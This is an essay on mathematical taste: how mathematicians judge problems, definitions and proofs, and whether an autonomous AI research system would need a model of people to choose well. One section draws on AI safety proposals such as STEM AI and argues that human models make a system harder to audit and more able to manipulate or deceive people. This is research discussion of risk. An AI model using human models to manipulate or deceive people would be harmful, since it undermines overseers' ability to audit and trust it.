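# Mathematical taste and whether an AI mathematician must model people

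## The choices a mathematical research system must make

Mathematical taste is the ability to judge which problems, definitions and results are worth attention. Mathematicians need it because logic gives them no reason to work on one true statement rather than another. Computer scientists have tried to give programs some form of taste since the 1970s, and this has become more pressing now that programs can prove hard theorems. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) mentions two cases from 2026. An internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about unit distances, and Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on its own, took eleven days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing the proof in a language a computer can check. People chose both targets, but mathematicians also explore without a target, deciding as they go which questions to formulate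 and which definitions to write down. A program that did research by itself would have to do the same, and it is not obvious that it could choose well while knowing nothing about the mathematicians who would read the results.

### Why true statements are not enough

Producing true statements takes no skill. A program can start with k true statements, join them in pairs with the word "and" to make new true statements, and then repeat the process with the results. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) use this procedure, which they call silly, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* to show how fast formal deduction grows. If "A and B" counts separately from "B and A", the k statements become k², then k⁴, then k⁸, and after j rounds the program has k^(2^j) of them. With ten statements at the start, the fifth round yields 10³² statements that nobody wants to read, each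 a string of 32 statements drawn from the original ten.

Faster computers help very little, so any system that explores mathematics has to ignore nearly all of it. A machine that could just manage the fourth round, with its 10¹⁶ statements, would have to become 10¹⁶ times faster to write out the fifth in the same time. Barkeshli and colleagues allow that an AI might work on a scale a million times larger than a human mathematician, but they regard even that as a small factor here.

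Formal mathematics consists of all the statements that follow from a set of axioms, whether or not anyone cares about them. Human mathematics is the small part of it that people find, value and record. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) also count as human mathematics the arguments that people would appreciate if an AI found them first. They think human mathematics differs from the rest in how far definitions and lemmas can shorten it. Barkeshli and colleagues give an example from outside human mathematics, a theorem stating that some long logical formula with no particular structure has a solution. Such a theorem may be true and very hard to prove without being the kind of thing people care about.

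The border between interesting and uninteresting mathematics is blurred. According to an old joke, if some whole numbers were uninteresting, the smallest of them would be interesting for that reason. Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that interest must fade out gradually. Aksenov and colleagues describe an odder case in a footnote. The Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, might be true but have no proof. It would then lie outside formal mathematics, and so outside human mathematics as they define it, although mathematicians have clearly found it interesting.

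In practice, a program decides which statements or concepts to pursue by giving each a number called an interestingness score. A simple score divides the length of the proof by the length of the statement, which favours short claims that are hard to prove. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes the space of possible definitions and conjectures as combinatorially vast, with most paths leading somewhere trivial or dull, so a program needs some such score to guide its search. However, Gangloff complains that the usual scores had never been measured against what mathematicians single out.

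### Four choices

A research system has to decide which problem to work on, which definitions to introduce, which lemmas to try and which results to report. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is simple enough to illustrate all four choices.

Mathematical research starts with a question, such as whether there are infinitely many primes. Barkeshli and colleagues describe automated discovery as a loop that begins with generating such a goal, and they list some simple ways to do it. A program can take a known fact of the form "A implies B" and conjecture that B implies A, or it can notice that a property holds in every example so far and conjecture that it always holds. These methods produce conjectures that are true more often than random statements are, but they produce a great many. The program must still pick the ones that it has a chance of settling, that aren't too easy,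 and that somebody would want settled.

The theorem also needs the concept of a prime. Logic doesn't favour this concept over that of a number with exactly three divisors, or of a number whose digits add up to eleven, and no proof can justify the choice, because a definition is neither true nor false. A good definition packs a long construction into one word, which shortens later proofs. But as Barkeshli and colleagues explain, each definition the program keeps is one more thing to remember and to try at each step, so a system that kept them all would soon again have too many options to search. They describe how to reward a program for introducing a good definition as an open research problem, because the benefit may arrive much later and in another part of the subject.

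Euclid's proof uses the lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. A well-placed lemma can greatly shorten the search for a proof. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that a blind search takes time roughly b^D, where b is the number of options at each step and D is the number of steps in the proof. With ten options and twenty steps, that comes to 10²⁰. A true lemma halfway along replaces this search with two searches of ten steps each, or 2 × 10¹⁰, which is five billion times less work. But the program has to guess the lemma beforehand, and the guess may be false or harder to prove than the theorem. Lemmas still have an advantage over problems and definitions. Because the theorem to be proved is fixed, the program can count a guess as useful when it leads to a finished proof, and learn from that much as it would from winning a game.

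A mathematical research system must also choose which results to report. A program exploring Euclid's argument might establish that 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 equals 59 × 509. This is correct and mildly instructive, because it shows that the product of the first few primes plus one need not be prime, but it belongs in a remark at most. One of Barkeshli and colleagues' ten criteria for an autonomous discovery system is that it must pick a small number of its proposals as particularly interesting, and only those count as its discoveries. They also want the system to have reasons for its selection, though not necessarily reasons in words. Gangloff sees selection as the pressing problem now, since programs already generate ideas, conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them.

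### What a proof checker settles

A proof assistant is a program in which people, or other programs, write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Lean is the one that appears most often below. Its core component, the kernel, checks each proof and accepts or rejects it. Mathematicians have built formal libraries for such programs, which are collections of definitions and machine-checked proofs that later work can use. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds hundreds of thousands of definitions, lemmas and theorems. Aksenov and colleagues use it as a stand-in for human mathematics as a whole. It is a rough stand-in because, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out, formal libraries contain many definitions and proofs that people find trivial.

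The kernel checks only correctness, so it would accept any of the 10³² strings of "and" just as it would accept Euclid's theorem. When OpenAI's model Astra produced ten results with Lean proofs, SiliconANGLE (2026) observed that the proofs remove the need to trust the model, but that a mathematician must still judge whether each result matters.

A mathematician must also confirm that the formal statement is the right one, which can be hard. Five experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the difficult part was determining whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced, not whether the formal proof was valid. OpenAI's first formal statement was a bit too weak to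 establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. In a statement three weeks earlier, Douglas and colleagues had described their task as checking that the definitions match the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Which definitions are standard depends on how physicists and mathematicians use their terms, so this check requires some knowledge of a community, even before anyone asks whether the theorem is important.

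*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a program can learn to choose well the way programs learned chess, by playing and being rewarded for success. The rules of chess define winning, whereas mathematical discovery is partly competitive and partly collaborative and is, according to the paper, hard to write down as a game of that kind. Interestingness is also hard to reward directly. The main approach so far has been for experts to supply a lot of intuition about the particular problem, for instance in low-dimensional topology, so the taste in the combined system is largely theirs. The paper also argues that a theorem prover alone is not an autonomous mathematician, since in a competition it only has to find one proof for a question someone else has set.

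### Models of people

If experts do not supply the taste, the system could get it from a model of the experts. A human model is any part of an AI system that represents or predicts human preferences, judgments or behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) uses the term for models that a system learns from people's stated preferences, actions or approval, and for attempts to imitate other aspects of human thinking. Its example is a program that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. A mathematical counterpart would predict whether a referee will find a theorem significant.

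Some safety researchers would like very capable systems to contain no models of people. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that such models make a system's work harder to audit independently, bring it closer to manipulating people and make the worst bugs worse. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes a design called STEM AI, which developers would train purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, using transparency tools to make sure that it reasons about nothing else. Without complex models of human behaviour, it should be much less able to deceive anyone. One drawback he sees is that a system kept away from human affairs would be of little use in aligning other AI systems with human aims. Mathematics seems well suited to this approach because a proof checker can grade the work without consulting anybody's opinion, and Kumar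 and Garrabrant name theorem proving as a well-specified task that is independent of humans. The strictest version would be a mathematics-only system, meant to have no knowledge of people or the wider world.

Someone must choose a theorem, though, before a system can prove it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks that seem independent of humans reveal at least a little about the human motives behind them, and that abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who designed them. In mathematics, how much is revealed depends on what the system is given. The axioms of arithmetic reveal very little about anyone, but a list of Erdős's problems reveals a fair amount about what he liked, and Mathlib records an enormous number of decisions about what deserved a name. A system could learn a human model from such traces, whether or not its designers wanted it to, but the traces are not themselves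 a model because they don't predict what a person will do.

How much a mathematics-only system would miss depends on what makes a theorem important, and Barkeshli and colleagues consider several possibilities. A theorem might stand out in the network of all provable statements, in which case a program might be able to recognize it from the mathematics alone. It might stand out only in relation to the mathematics that people already have, and the program would then need that record but perhaps no account of the people who made it. Or the reasons might be human, as when a problem becomes important partly because everyone has failed to solve it for a century. If formal mathematics has no notable structure that picks out the human part, they write, AIs that are to discover mathematics "must first understand us".

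The first question is whether autonomous research can do without a model of people. The answer may differ between a system that develops its own mathematics by its own standards and a system whose discoveries are supposed to interest human mathematicians. If research does need a model of people, the second question is what that model would have to contain. A few numerical weights fitted to the theorems that mathematicians have singled out would qualify, and so would a language model that can write in the voice of a referee and guess which errors the referee will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation applies far more strongly to the language model than to the weights.

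## How mathematicians judge problems, definitions and results

A program that predicts what a referee will find significant has to reproduce a judgment that referees themselves have trouble explaining. Several eminent mathematicians have nevertheless written down what they look for. They mention many of the same qualities, such as depth and beauty, but disagree about which matter most, and even about whether a theorem is valuable in itself or for what people get out of it.

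### What mathematicians say they value

The English number theorist G. H. Hardy gave the most famous account of how mathematicians judge their work in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He thought mathematicians make patterns out of ideas, and that the first test of a pattern is beauty. But he found good chess problems beautiful and still trivial, so he also required mathematics to be serious. A serious theorem connects significant ideas, and an idea is significant if it has natural links to many others. His example of a fact that isn't serious, taken from a book of recreations, is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (4 × 2178 and 9 × 1089), apart from trivial cases. A puzzle column might print this, but neither the statement nor the proof extends to anything else.

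Hardy thought that significant ideas need generality and depth. A general idea turns up in the proofs of many kinds of theorem, although he warned that too much generality makes mathematics insipid. To explain depth, he pictured mathematical ideas in layers, where facts about one layer may require ideas from a layer below. Euclid's theorem about primes is important but not very deep, because its proof uses only divisibility. The theorem that estimates how many primes lie below a large number is much deeper, because it requires the modern theory of functions. Depth is also different from difficulty, since irrational numbers are a deep idea that no mathematician now finds hard. Hardy admitted that he could not define either generality or depth precisely, and he believed that people learn to recognize significant ideas only through years of familiarity with them.

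In *The Mathematician*, von Neumann (1947) gives aesthetic judgment an even larger role. He points out that theoretical physicists mostly get their problems from outside, when an experiment contradicts a theory and someone has to resolve the conflict, while a mathematician who gets stuck is free to turn to something else. He concludes that mathematicians choose problems and judge their successes mainly on aesthetic grounds, though he concedes that he can't prove this without going through many technical cases.

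He also thought this freedom was dangerous. A subject far from its origins in experience tends to develop along the line of least resistance and split into many insignificant branches. Neighbouring subjects with closer ties to the world can prevent this, and so can people with exceptionally good taste. But once the style has become baroque, the only remedy von Neumann saw was to bring in fresh empirical ideas. Hardy, who found the useful parts of mathematics rather dull, felt no such need. If von Neumann is right, a mathematics-only system has a problem, since it has no experience of the world to return to. But his own examples make this less certain, because mathematicians developed differential geometry and group theory with no application in mind, and both later became very useful in physics.

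In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) measures success by whether people come to understand mathematics better. He gives the example of the controversial computer proof that four colours are enough for any map. In his view, few mathematicians really doubted the theorem, but they were bothered that they couldn't understand why it was true. He compares this to a beginner printing out the first 10,000 primes and then realizing he didn't want a list of answers. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) applies the idea to Fermat's Last Theorem. A valid but opaque machine proof in 1990 would have settled whether the theorem was true, but mathematicians would still have lacked the ideas that made the real proof important.

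Hardy believed that mathematical reality lies outside us and that mathematicians merely observe it, so a deep theorem would be deep even if no one could follow its proof. Thurston's criterion, by contrast, makes no sense without people. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston had a personal stake, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized him for never fully publishing a proof about the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn called him a mathematician of extraordinary power who should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. So even mathematicians who agree that the aim is understanding have to decide whose understanding counts.

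In *What is good mathematics?*, Tao (2007) lists 21 kinds of good mathematics, including rigour, beauty, depth, exposition, applications and good taste, without choosing among them, and he leaves the list open-ended. Mathematicians have no agreed way to weigh these qualities against each other, and he thinks the right weights depend on the field. A young field may need bold conjectures and experiments, while an old one may need a theory that organizes its accumulated results. Pursuing one or two qualities at the expense of the rest can damage a field. It may fill up with astounding conjectures that nobody can hope to prove, or produce ever more elegant proofs of classical results and nothing new. A program that judges mathematics by a single fixed interestingness score could go wrong in the same ways.

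Tao does see one sign of an underlying unity, in that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. His example is Szemerédi's theorem, which states that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers includes evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured it while trying to improve the numerical estimates in an older theorem, a choice Tao credits to good taste. Endre Szemerédi's proof was very hard to follow, but mathematicians found many unexpected uses for one of its lemmas, on how to approximate huge networks by simpler ones. Hillel Furstenberg then found a completely different proof using dynamical systems, and his method led to further theorems that still had no elementary proof when Tao wrote.

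This test works best in hindsight. The mathematician Peter Shor suggested a similar one in a comment on Woit's (2022) blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* He has often seen an established theorem in one area turn out to be exactly the tool another area needed, and he suspects this happens because the people who developed it had good taste. He wondered whether it would keep happening if computers chose the research directions. To judge new work, which has not yet led to anything, Tao relies on an experienced mathematician's sense that it belongs to a larger puzzle. Inglis and Aberdein (2014) say in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* that this can't be the whole explanation, because students without such experience can also appreciate the beauty of some arguments.

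### Definitions and the Legendre symbol

Definitions are a useful test of whether value lies in the mathematics, because nobody can defend a definition by proving it. Mathematicians still speak of finding the "right" or "natural" definition, and Tappenden (2008), in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, argues that finding one can be an advance in knowledge. One mark of a good definition is that it is fruitful, meaning that it leads to significant consequences and not just empty ones such as "A and A". Tappenden concentrates on consequences that are significant because they help answer a "why?" question that mathematicians are asking.

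His main example comes from arithmetic with remainders. Working modulo 7 means treating numbers as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by 7. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. So 1, 2 and 4 are squares modulo 7, while 3, 5 and 6 are not. For an odd prime p, the Legendre symbol (n/p), which is not a fraction, records this information:

- (n/p) = 1 if n is a square modulo p and p does not divide n
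- (n/p) = −1 if n is not a square modulo p
- (n/p) = 0 if p divides n

Thus (2/7) = 1, (3/7) = −1 and (14/7) = 0.

The symbol is useful for stating a theorem called quadratic reciprocity. Take two different odd primes p and q, and ask whether p is a square modulo q and whether q is a square modulo p. The two answers are the same unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case they are opposite. For example, 5 and 11 are each a square modulo the other. For 3 and 7 the answers differ, since 7 is a square modulo 3 but 3 is not a square modulo 7. The Legendre symbol combines both cases in one line:

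(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

For 3 and 7, the exponent is 2 × 6 / 4 = 3, so the product is −1 and the answers must be opposite. The symbol also shortens proofs. Carl Friedrich Gauss's first proof of the theorem had eight cases, and Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slightly generalized symbol to reduce them to two.

Stating the theorem on one line looks a bit like cheating, because someone first had to pack the cases into the symbol. In Tappenden's strong version of this objection, the symbol is a hack that helps people because of accidental facts about human psychology. It is easy to unify things by a trick. For example, someone could define a property that applies to anything that is either a milkshake or Saturn, and then announce a unified theory of both.

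Tappenden answers the objection by looking at how the symbol behaves as a function. It is multiplicative, meaning that (mn/p) always equals (m/p)(n/p). Modulo 7, for instance, neither 3 nor 5 is a square, but their product 15 leaves remainder 1, which is a square, matching −1 × −1 = 1. Functions with this property are usually well behaved. The values 1 and −1 were not arbitrary either. According to *The Legendre Symbol*, a section of an online textbook, Adrien-Marie Legendre had earlier discovered that certain powers always leave a remainder of 1 or −1. In modern terms, n raised to the power (p−1)/2 leaves the remainder (n/p), with −1 standing for p−1. Modulo 7 the power is 3, and 2³ = 8 leaves 1 while 3³ = 27 leaves 6, or −1.

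The more important evidence took far longer to appear. Gauss and his successors looked for similar laws about cubes, fourth powers and so on, and found they had to extend the whole numbers to larger number systems. David Hilbert made finding the most general such law the ninth problem on his list. The solution, Artin reciprocity, came nearly two centuries after Leonhard Euler first studied the subject. It centres on a function, the Artin symbol, whose inputs are a number system and a generalized prime. For the inputs that correspond to quadratic reciprocity, the Artin symbol becomes the Legendre symbol. Tappenden therefore calls this the Legendre symbol's "real definition", even though the symbol was first defined differently.

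The definition of "prime" also changed. At school, a prime is a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Under an alternative definition, whenever a prime divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. The two definitions agree for ordinary whole numbers but differ for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. Among these numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Here 2 has no proper factors, so it meets the school definition, but it divides the second product without dividing either factor. Number theorists adopted the alternative definition because the most significant facts about primes turned out to depend on it.

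The case for calling the symbol natural rests partly on mathematics and partly on what mathematicians think. Much of the evidence is mathematical. The symbol would respect multiplication, and would be a special case of the Artin symbol, even if nobody had noticed. But Tappenden admits that anyone can invent more general versions of a given function, and that most of them will be completely uninteresting. In favour of the Artin symbol, he cites the surprising number of fields that its theory connects, and mathematicians' acceptance of the theory as an explanation of why two unrelated primes should affect each other. The connections are theorems, but people wanted an explanation because they did not expect the result, and expectations differ. Many modern number theorists find a proof based on dividing the circle into equal parts especially natural. Gauss had such a proof but preferred a more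 direct one, complaining that his other proofs came from sources "much too remote".

The naturalness of the Legendre symbol seems to have been mostly a fact about mathematics, which mathematicians found because of the questions they chose to ask. A program that already had modern number theory could recognize the symbol as special without any information about people. In Legendre's day, the program would have had only the simpler clues and would have needed some reason to devote two centuries' worth of work to reciprocity laws instead of to another generalization.

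Other definitions may depend more on the needs of their readers. Thurston remarks that names such as "group" and "manifold", which replaced long technical phrases, made it much easier to communicate experts' insights, whether or not they gave experts any new ones.

### How judgments become shared priorities

Mathematicians rarely choose alone, because they learn what others value from lists of problems, prizes, journals, textbooks and supervisors. Hilbert's list helped to direct work on reciprocity, and the conjectures of Erdős and Turán did the same for sequences. Prizes publicly reward particular qualities. Inglis and Aberdein note that nine of the first eleven citations for the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, called the winner or the work "deep", and that the other two praised beauty and ingenuity. Tao counts pages in top journals among the scarce resources of mathematics,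 along with money, time, talent and attention. He thinks each field needs at least a partial consensus about what to value so that it can allocate these resources well. He wants mathematicians to keep debating and revising that consensus, because a field can agree on the wrong direction.

Textbooks pass on the definitions that mathematicians adopted, but can leave out some of the reasons for adopting them. Thurston describes how a group of mathematicians can keep ideas going for years in conversation, while newcomers take the written record more literally. Formalism is easier to write down than other ways of thinking, so it tends to displace them over time.

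Thurston's own career shows how supervisors and colleagues can steer mathematicians away from a subject. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. He believes plenty of interesting and approachable questions were left. He blames the exodus partly on his papers, which assumed a background few readers had, and partly on the system of credit, since newcomers wanted theorems of their own to prove as well as an understanding of the subject. Thurston also says mathematicians follow fads because they dislike being lonely and have trouble staying excited about a subject their colleagues ignore.

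This makes it harder to learn taste from the historical record. A count of papers on foliations would show interest collapsing, and a program using that count might infer that the questions had become dull. Thurston attributed the collapse to hard papers and a shortage of credit.

### Do mathematicians agree?

Inglis and Aberdein studied the vocabulary of mathematical judgment with a method that psychologists use to study personality. They asked 255 mathematicians, 146 of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale. They then used factor analysis to find groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. They found five groups and discarded one because it mainly contained words like "careless" and "flimsy" that hardly anyone applied to their chosen proof. They named the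 remaining four dimensions aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

The results contradict a common belief that beautiful proofs are simple. The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. "Beautiful" correlated more strongly with "enlightening" (0.57) and "deep" (0.53). The results partly support Hardy's views. As he would have expected, "deep" fell among the aesthetic words and "difficult" under intricacy. But "general", the other quality he demanded of significant ideas, was not strongly tied to any dimension, perhaps because the study asked about proofs, while Hardy had ideas and theorems in mind.

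Four dimensions are far fewer than Tao's 21 qualities, but the five original groups together accounted for only 44.7% of the variation in the ratings, so finer distinctions could account for much of the rest. The study also couldn't measure how much participants agreed, because each rated a different proof.

The researchers therefore ran another study, reported in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), in which 112 mathematicians rated the same proof. The theorem states that for any finite set of points in the plane that do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. To prove it, take each line through at least two of the points, pair it with each point of the set not on it, and choose the pair with the smallest distance between line and point. Drop a perpendicular from the chosen point to the chosen line. If the line contained three points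 of the set, two of them would lie on the same side of the perpendicular, possibly with one at its foot. The one nearer the foot would then be less than the smallest distance from the line joining the other to the chosen point, which is a contradiction. The proof appears in *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of supposedly perfect proofs, and the book's editors call this one "simply the best".

Most participants were less impressed. On an aesthetic scale running from 4 to 20, 60.4% rated the proof below the midpoint and 31.5% above it. A statistical analysis sorted the mathematicians into three groups:

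| Participants | How they rated the proof |
|---|---|
| 51 | Beautiful, precise and useful, with little intricacy |
| 25 | Useful, but low on the other dimensions |
| 36 | Low on every dimension, especially aesthetics |

Neither career stage nor a background in pure or applied mathematics significantly predicted the ratings, and the researchers say they have no good hypothesis about what does. They see this as a problem for philosophers who present a proof, call it explanatory or beautiful, and expect readers to agree. They count Tappenden among the philosophers who argue from examples, though his case for the Legendre symbol also relies on theorems.

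One short proof is too little evidence to conclude that taste is purely personal. A strict judge and a generous judge will seem to disagree about a single proof even if they would rank ten proofs in the same order. For a program that has to choose between theorems, the relevant measure is the ranking, and testing whether judges agree on it takes data on many items. People may also agree more about which problems are important than about which proofs are beautiful.

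When mathematicians do agree, they may be copying one another. In a further experiment, Inglis and Aberdein found that mathematicians' aesthetic judgments of proofs tend to conform to others' judgments (*Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*). A model trained on published opinions could therefore learn a proof's reputation instead of its aesthetic qualities.

### When proofs become cheap

Mathematicians have disagreed even about what counts as a proof. Von Neumann recalls that in the 1920s L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl rejected common ways of reasoning about existence, which threatened about half of modern mathematics. Most mathematicians kept using these methods, partly because the results were elegant and useful. Von Neumann admits that his own view of mathematical truth changed three times during the episode.

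In a thought experiment that Woit quotes, the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh imagines a program called Aleph(0) that teaches itself school and college mathematics and works through every exercise in a large series of graduate textbooks. The next morning, mathematicians everywhere can download copies of it, and Venkatesh asks how mathematics would change over the following decade. Mathematicians admire a solution partly because many people have failed to find it, so a program that finds solutions easily would probably take away one of their reasons for caring.

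By late 2026 mathematicians faced something close to this situation. An AI system had supplied the decisive step in a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of primes and had been one of the most famous open problems. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) calls the gap between that certified proof and a human explanation of it an "understanding debt". The person who released the proof says he doesn't fully understand it. Three days after the proof was certified, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration whose goals included a human-readable proof.

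In a September 2026 statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Tao, had already objected to the race to solve famous problems. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating such problems as a benchmark. When people had to find the proofs, solving a famous problem usually brought new understanding, so mathematicians could reward solutions and get understanding too. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2026) describes the view behind the benchmark as a "checklist model", in which progress means proving what people have fairly recently designated as major problems. She contrasts it with an open-ended model, in which progress remains subject to negotiation about human purposes.

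Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to take charge of how mathematics is valued. Critics sometimes accuse them of moving the goalposts when they stop being impressed by what machines can do, and he replies that moving the goalposts is part of their job. All theorems are equally true and few have direct applications, so in his view their significance comes from the value that people assign to them. Nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the value of gold if someone invented alchemy. Braverman allows that AI can help to explore and evaluate questions, but insists that it can't decide what matters to mathematicians.

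In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) also expect people to keep formulating questions and deciding which come first. They are less categorical than Braverman, conceding that AI may eventually do this better too. Even then, they would want mathematicians involved, because mathematics is meant to expand human knowledge and because its role in human culture requires people to interpret it. They also want the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records.

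Braverman's argument is about who has the authority to decide what is valuable, and a machine might still predict those decisions very well. His claim that people assign all the value is also stronger than he needs. The Legendre symbol had its place in number theory whether or not anyone approved of it, and mathematicians can discover that they have undervalued something. His claim that priorities can change when proofs become easy to produce is more convincing. A model fitted to the problems that people admired in 2020 would give difficulty the weight it had when proofs were harder to produce.

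### What a program would need to know

Some of these criteria concern the mathematics itself. A program could examine how many kinds of proof use an idea, which is close to Hardy's generality, or how much theory a result requires, which is one part of his depth. It could also test whether a function respects multiplication or whether one definition is a special case of another. None of this requires knowledge of people, but the program would need some other way to decide which proofs and theories to examine.

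Other criteria depend on the reader. Hardy admired proofs that combine inevitability and economy with surprise, and surprise depends on what the reader expected. Fruitfulness depends partly on the reader, because a program can count consequences but still has to decide which ones are significant. Understanding depends on the reader most. Thurston found that he could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts would have needed an hour's lecture first, and that the reverse was true for other parts. A program meant to produce enlightening proofs would have to account for which of these audiences it was writing for.

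## Measuring interest from mathematics alone

Several qualities that mathematicians look for, such as Hardy's generality and depth, are at least partly facts about how theorems connect with each other. If those facts were enough, a program could acquire taste by studying mathematics, without any data about mathematicians. It would use an intrinsic measure, an interestingness score computed only from statements, proofs and their dependencies.

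An intrinsic measure can work only to the extent that theorems are important because of their place in formal mathematics or in human mathematics, two of the possible sources of importance that Barkeshli and colleagues consider. It cannot capture reasons that are purely human.

### Efficiency, hubs and bottlenecks

The main measure that Barkeshli and colleagues propose is efficiency. The cost of a proof is the total length of all the statements in it. If m(P) is the cost of the cheapest proof of a statement P, and l(P) is the length of P itself, then the efficiency is

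E(P) = m(P) / l(P)

Suppose a theorem takes 20 symbols to state and its shortest proof has 50 lines of 40 symbols each, or 2,000 symbols. Its efficiency is the ratio of the two lengths, which is 100. Anyone who needs the result can quote the 20-symbol statement instead of repeating the proof. Barkeshli and colleagues picture mathematics as a willow tree in which the height of a statement above the ground is its length. Important theorems are leaves near the ground on branches that first climb high, because their statements are short but their proofs pass through longer ones.

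The score only makes sense relative to the theorems the program can already quote. Joining two theorems like the one above with "and" gives a statement of 41 symbols. A proof from the axioms takes about 4,041 symbols, so the statement's efficiency is 99, although nobody would want it. If the program may quote both theorems, the proof shrinks to 81 symbols and the efficiency falls to about 2. One of Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria for a discovery system accordingly measures the difficulty of a new theorem against the system's current knowledge.

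No program can calculate m(P) for every statement, because it could then also be used to determine which statements have proofs, and that problem is undecidable. Barkeshli and colleagues avoid this by considering only deductions up to a fixed depth. The result then depends on the depth chosen, which is one reason they regard interest as partly contingent.

Barkeshli and colleagues also consider a theorem's position in the network of deductions. A hub is a statement from which unusually many deductions eventually lead to other important statements. A bottleneck connects clusters that have few other links, as when the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem joined different fields. In formal mathematics every statement has infinitely many consequences, so a program would have to give less weight to long or remote ones. They are not sure that any suitable weighting exists, other than ignoring everything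 beyond a certain size.

In a finite library, the program can count the links between items. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts 8.4 million of these dependencies. The second most cited item, with 69,580 citations, is the statement that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result about numbers that leave given remainders, is not in the top 100. Lean inserts 74.2% of the links automatically, so the count partly measures how the software works. Other heavily cited items, such as the real numbers and topological spaces, are ones any mathematician would call central. A fairer test would drop the automatic links and count only paths that lead to important statements, but then the program would need another way to recognize importance.

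### Compression and place notation

Aksenov and colleagues make the strongest case for an intrinsic measure. It builds on their idea that human mathematics stands out for its compression, meaning that people shorten statements and proofs by naming and reusing repeated structure. They model this compression on the way people write numbers.

In a language whose only numeral is 1, the number 999 takes 999 symbols. With names for 10 and 100, it takes nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones, or 27 symbols. With a name for 1,000 as well, 9,999 takes 36 symbols. Each new name therefore makes the range ten times larger with only nine more symbols.

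More names can make numbers even shorter to write, but people have to remember the names. Every whole number is a sum of at most four squares, so if each square had a name, no number would need more than four symbols. For example, 999 = 961 + 36 + 1 + 1. This takes about a thousand names for the numbers up to a million, whereas the powers of ten take six. Aksenov and colleagues think that human mathematics, like place notation, uses a few names to shorten expressions enormously because people have limited memory.

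Place notation works so well partly because order doesn't matter in a sum. There are only 101 different strings of 100 *a*s and *b*s if all that matters is how many of each letter they contain. If order matters there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, too many for a modest list of names to give them all short descriptions. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if order matters, and the number of names of each length grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, then names shorten the descriptions of the hardest strings by at most a constant factor. Shortening them by more than that requires the number of names to grow exponentially.

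Aksenov and colleagues claim that the human part of mathematics compresses like strings in which order is irrelevant, even though formal proofs are strings in which order matters. Compressibility depends mainly on how quickly the number of possible strings grows with length, and some systems in which order matters also grow slowly and compress just as well. The researchers infer that the number of possible strings grows polynomially in human mathematics but exponentially in formal mathematics.

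### Measurements in Mathlib

To test the theory, they measured 463,719 items in an October 2025 version of Mathlib:

| Quantity | Meaning | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Longest chain of names down to Lean's basic terms | Up to about 300 |
| Written length | Number of words and symbols in the source text | Median mostly between 50 and 120, whatever the depth |
| Expanded length | Number of basic terms after replacing every name by what it stands for | Roughly doubles with each level of depth, up to about 10¹⁰⁴ |

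The longest item is a theorem in algebraic geometry. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that its written proof is about 600 lines long, while the expanded version would have far more terms than there are atoms in the observable universe.

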